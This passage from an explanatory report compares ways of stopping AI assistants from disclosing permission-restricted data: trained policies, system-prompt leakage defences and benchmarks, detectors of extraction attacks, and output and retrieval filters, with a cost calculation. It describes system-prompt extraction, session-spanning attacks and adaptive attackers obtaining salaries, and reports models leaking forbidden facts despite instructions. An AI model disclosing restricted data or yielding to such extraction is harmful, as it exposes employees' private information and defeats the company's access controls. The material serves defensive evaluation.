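A company can train a model to apply its permissions. Srivastav and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded answers whose level of detail suited the user's role, and a judge model lowered the score for each forbidden fact that it found, including paraphrases. The table shows how often the models disclosed forbidden facts:

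| Model | Company records, policy in the prompt | Company records, trained | Medical records, policy in the prompt | Medical records, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 46.5% | 6.3% | 58.1% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.6% | 14.8% | 45.2% | 38.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48.9% | 16.6% | 52.6% | 27.2% |

Much of the improvement came from the penalty for forbidden facts. When the researchers removed it, Qwen's rate on company records rose from 6.3% to 31.2%. But the method barely helped Llama with medical records, so a company can't assume it will work on another model or another kind of data.

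Hemken and colleagues report higher accuracy on a simpler task, deciding whether to grant or deny a request. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters made the right decision 98% of the time when it saw the relevant rule, compared with 79% for the students. However, the same model was right 96% of the time without seeing any rule. The training and test requests came from the same generator, so the model had probably learned patterns in them that gave away the answer. The study also excluded attempts to trick the model, so the 98% figure does not apply to attackers.

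*Permit* (2026) argues for enforcing permissions inside the model as well as outside it. Filters on documents and fields reduce direct leaks, but they give little assurance that the model follows the permissions when it uses the remaining data. The paper's method adjusts the model's internal representations as the model generates text, and can run alongside ordinary permission checks.

In all three approaches, the model still processes data that the requester isn't allowed to see. Training makes disclosure less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a low probability of disclosure for every request. It also fixes the policy in advance, so a company that creates a new role or reclassifies data may have to retrain the model, whereas an administrator can change a permission list in minutes. Srivastav and colleagues also rely on other software to verify the user's role.

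### After the model replies

#### Seven defences compared

Yang and colleagues compared seven defences on LeakBench, a benchmark they built from 50 real system prompts. For each of three small open models, they used 200 attacks and about 5,000 ordinary requests. A judge model scored how much of the system prompt leaked and how useful the ordinary answers were, both on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Defence | Leak score (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
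|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of added instruction | 5.3–7.1 | 6.0–7.6 |
| Output detection (PromptKeeper) | 2.5–5.9 | 4.0–5.6 |
| Learned prompt (PromptObfuscation, two models) | 1.1 | 4.3–5.3 |
| Learned prompt (SysVec) | 1.1–2.0 | 4.0–4.4 |

Added instructions kept the answers useful but allowed the most leakage overall. Output detection worked well on two of the models, but on Llama-3.1-8B it scored 5.9, no better than some of the added instructions. PromptKeeper flags statistically unusual replies, but ordinary answers to open-ended questions varied so much that it flagged many of them too.

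Learned prompts, which replace the text of the system prompt with trained vectors, leaked least. But the training examples did not cover everything the original instructions made the model do, so ordinary answers got worse. The researchers' own defence keeps the written prompt and adds trained vectors after the rule. It was about as secure and over 33% more useful on average, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a company using a commercial service doesn't have.

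LeakBench measures how well instructions are protected, and instructions rarely change. A company using a learned prompt to protect its payroll, however, would have to retrain the prompt whenever a salary changed. The scores are therefore better evidence of a trade-off between security and usefulness than of how well any particular product would protect a payroll.

#### Detecting attacks before the reply

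Some detectors look for attacks before the model replies. One by Zhang and colleagues measures how likely the model is to announce a disclosure. It scored at least 0.94 on unfamiliar attacks with all 11 open models they tested, where guessing would score 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, it added about 10 milliseconds per request. The scores measure only how well the detector ranks requests. The company still has to choose a threshold, which determines how many attacks get through and how many harmless requests the detector blocks.

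*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that examines a whole session, because an attacker can spread an attack over questions that each seem harmless. The detector links similar questions in a graph and classifies the resulting pattern. It added about 33 milliseconds per question and wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless ones. Adaptive attack programs extracted the exact prompt in at most 1% of attempts against it, and part of the prompt in up to 9%. The detector doesn't cover instructions hidden in documents or attackers who use several accounts, and the researchers do not claim that it guarantees confidentiality.

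These detectors are designed to recognise attempts to extract hidden text. An engineer who politely asks for Ana's salary may use the same words as an HR manager, so the text alone can't show that his request is forbidden.

#### Checking the reply against permissions

An output filter for the staff assistant would need to identify the user and look up which salaries they may see, using the same permission table as a retrieval filter. It could then search each reply for the other salaries. This would catch most exact disclosures with little overhead, but it would miss approximations, comparisons and statistical traces. A company with a reliable table should use it before retrieval and keep the output filter to catch mistakes, such as a wrongly labeled file.

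### When a disclosure rule is enough

A disclosure rule is reasonable when every requester is already entitled to the data. If only HR managers can use the assistant, the rule might tell it to leave individual salaries out of summaries unless the manager asks for them. If the assistant breaks the rule, the manager sees a figure that she could have looked up, but the company still has to consider where she sends the summary.

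Relying on a natural-language instruction alone can also be reasonable when disclosure would do little harm, as with the theme of a team's surprise party or a meeting's draft agenda.

The strongest argument for a disclosure rule is that it can express norms that no permission list captures. Srivastav and colleagues point out that labeling every passage is impractical because large companies have millions of documents that mix confidential and ordinary information. A summary is also new text, so it has no permissions attached. A manager might be entitled to the conclusions of a board report but not the names of possible takeover targets. A document filter would have to show her the whole report or none of it, while an instruction can tell the model to leave out the names.

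This argument shows why a company may need a flexible rule, but it doesn't show that models will follow one. With such a policy in the prompt, even GPT-5.1 disclosed forbidden facts in 18% of company cases. Relying on the rule would be justified if the company had:

- a live test of the exact model, prompt and application, using requests it had not used to choose the wording;
- an upper limit on the failure rate that gives a tolerable number of disclosures per year, based on exposures in its own logs;
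- a test with an adaptive attacker who gets at least as many tries as the application allows a real user;
- an estimate of the worst single disclosure as well as the average one;
- a plan to monitor the application and repeat the tests after every change.

David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine their attempts, and failed calls can be an early warning.

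If one disclosure could endanger someone or end the business, a low average leak rate is not enough, and the company should keep the data out of the model's context.

### Working out the decision

The expected number of disclosures per year is

exposures per year × failure rate per exposure

Suppose the log of 10,000 requests in the earlier audit covers one year. It contained 1,200 exposures, and reviewers found that 18 of them (1.5%) led to a disclosure. With a permission filter on the search, 30 exposures would remain. The failure rate may change when the context changes, so it is worth trying several values:

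| Design | Exposures | Disclosures at 0.5% | At 1.5% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 1,200 | 6 | 18 | 60 |
| Rule and retrieval filter | 30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.5 |

At a failure rate of 1.5%, the filter reduces the expected number of leaks from 18 a year to about one every two years. To get the same result through better wording alone, the company would have to lower the failure rate to 0.0375%. Showing that it had done so would take about 8,000 independent trials without a failure.

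The calculation assumes that the exposures the filter misses lead to disclosures about as often as the ones it removes. If most of the 18 disclosures came from the 30 exposures it misses, the filter would help much less. The company can check by counting how many of the 18 involved a record that the filter would have removed.

An output filter that catches 85% of disclosures would reduce the 18 disclosures to 2.7. If it wrongly flagged 2% of clean replies, it would also block about 200 of them a year. The retrieval filter leaves fewer disclosures and does not depend on recognising a salary in every possible form.

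The company can now compare the filter's cost with the harm it prevents. Suppose the retrieval filter costs 10,000 a year to maintain, and missing permissions cause 200 legitimate requests a year to fail, each costing 20 in staff time. The total is 14,000 a year. Since the filter prevents about 17.5 disclosures, it is worthwhile if the average disclosure does more than about 800 in harm. A single dispute over unequal pay could easily cost more than that.

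A much better model would change the result. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the filter would prevent only about 1.2 disclosures a year, and each would have to cost the company about 12,000 to justify the filter. But the company would have to measure that rate in a test, and the rate would have to hold even for the employees who try hardest to obtain salaries. In the specimen test, the attacking program obtained a salary in 17% of its runs. If two employees a year were as persistent and successful as the program, the company should expect about one successful attack every three years, in addition to accidental disclosures. A single successful attacker could collect many salaries.

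The same calculation can favour a disclosure rule. Suppose another assistant summarises meeting notes, with a rule not to mention who made each suggestion. It handles 5,000 notes a year and breaks the rule on 2% of them. Each failure causes embarrassment valued at 10 on average, for a total of 1,000 a year. Removing the names from the archive would cost 30,000. Even if the true failure rate were twice as high, the company would do better to keep the rule, as long as none of the notes contains something like a harassment complaint.
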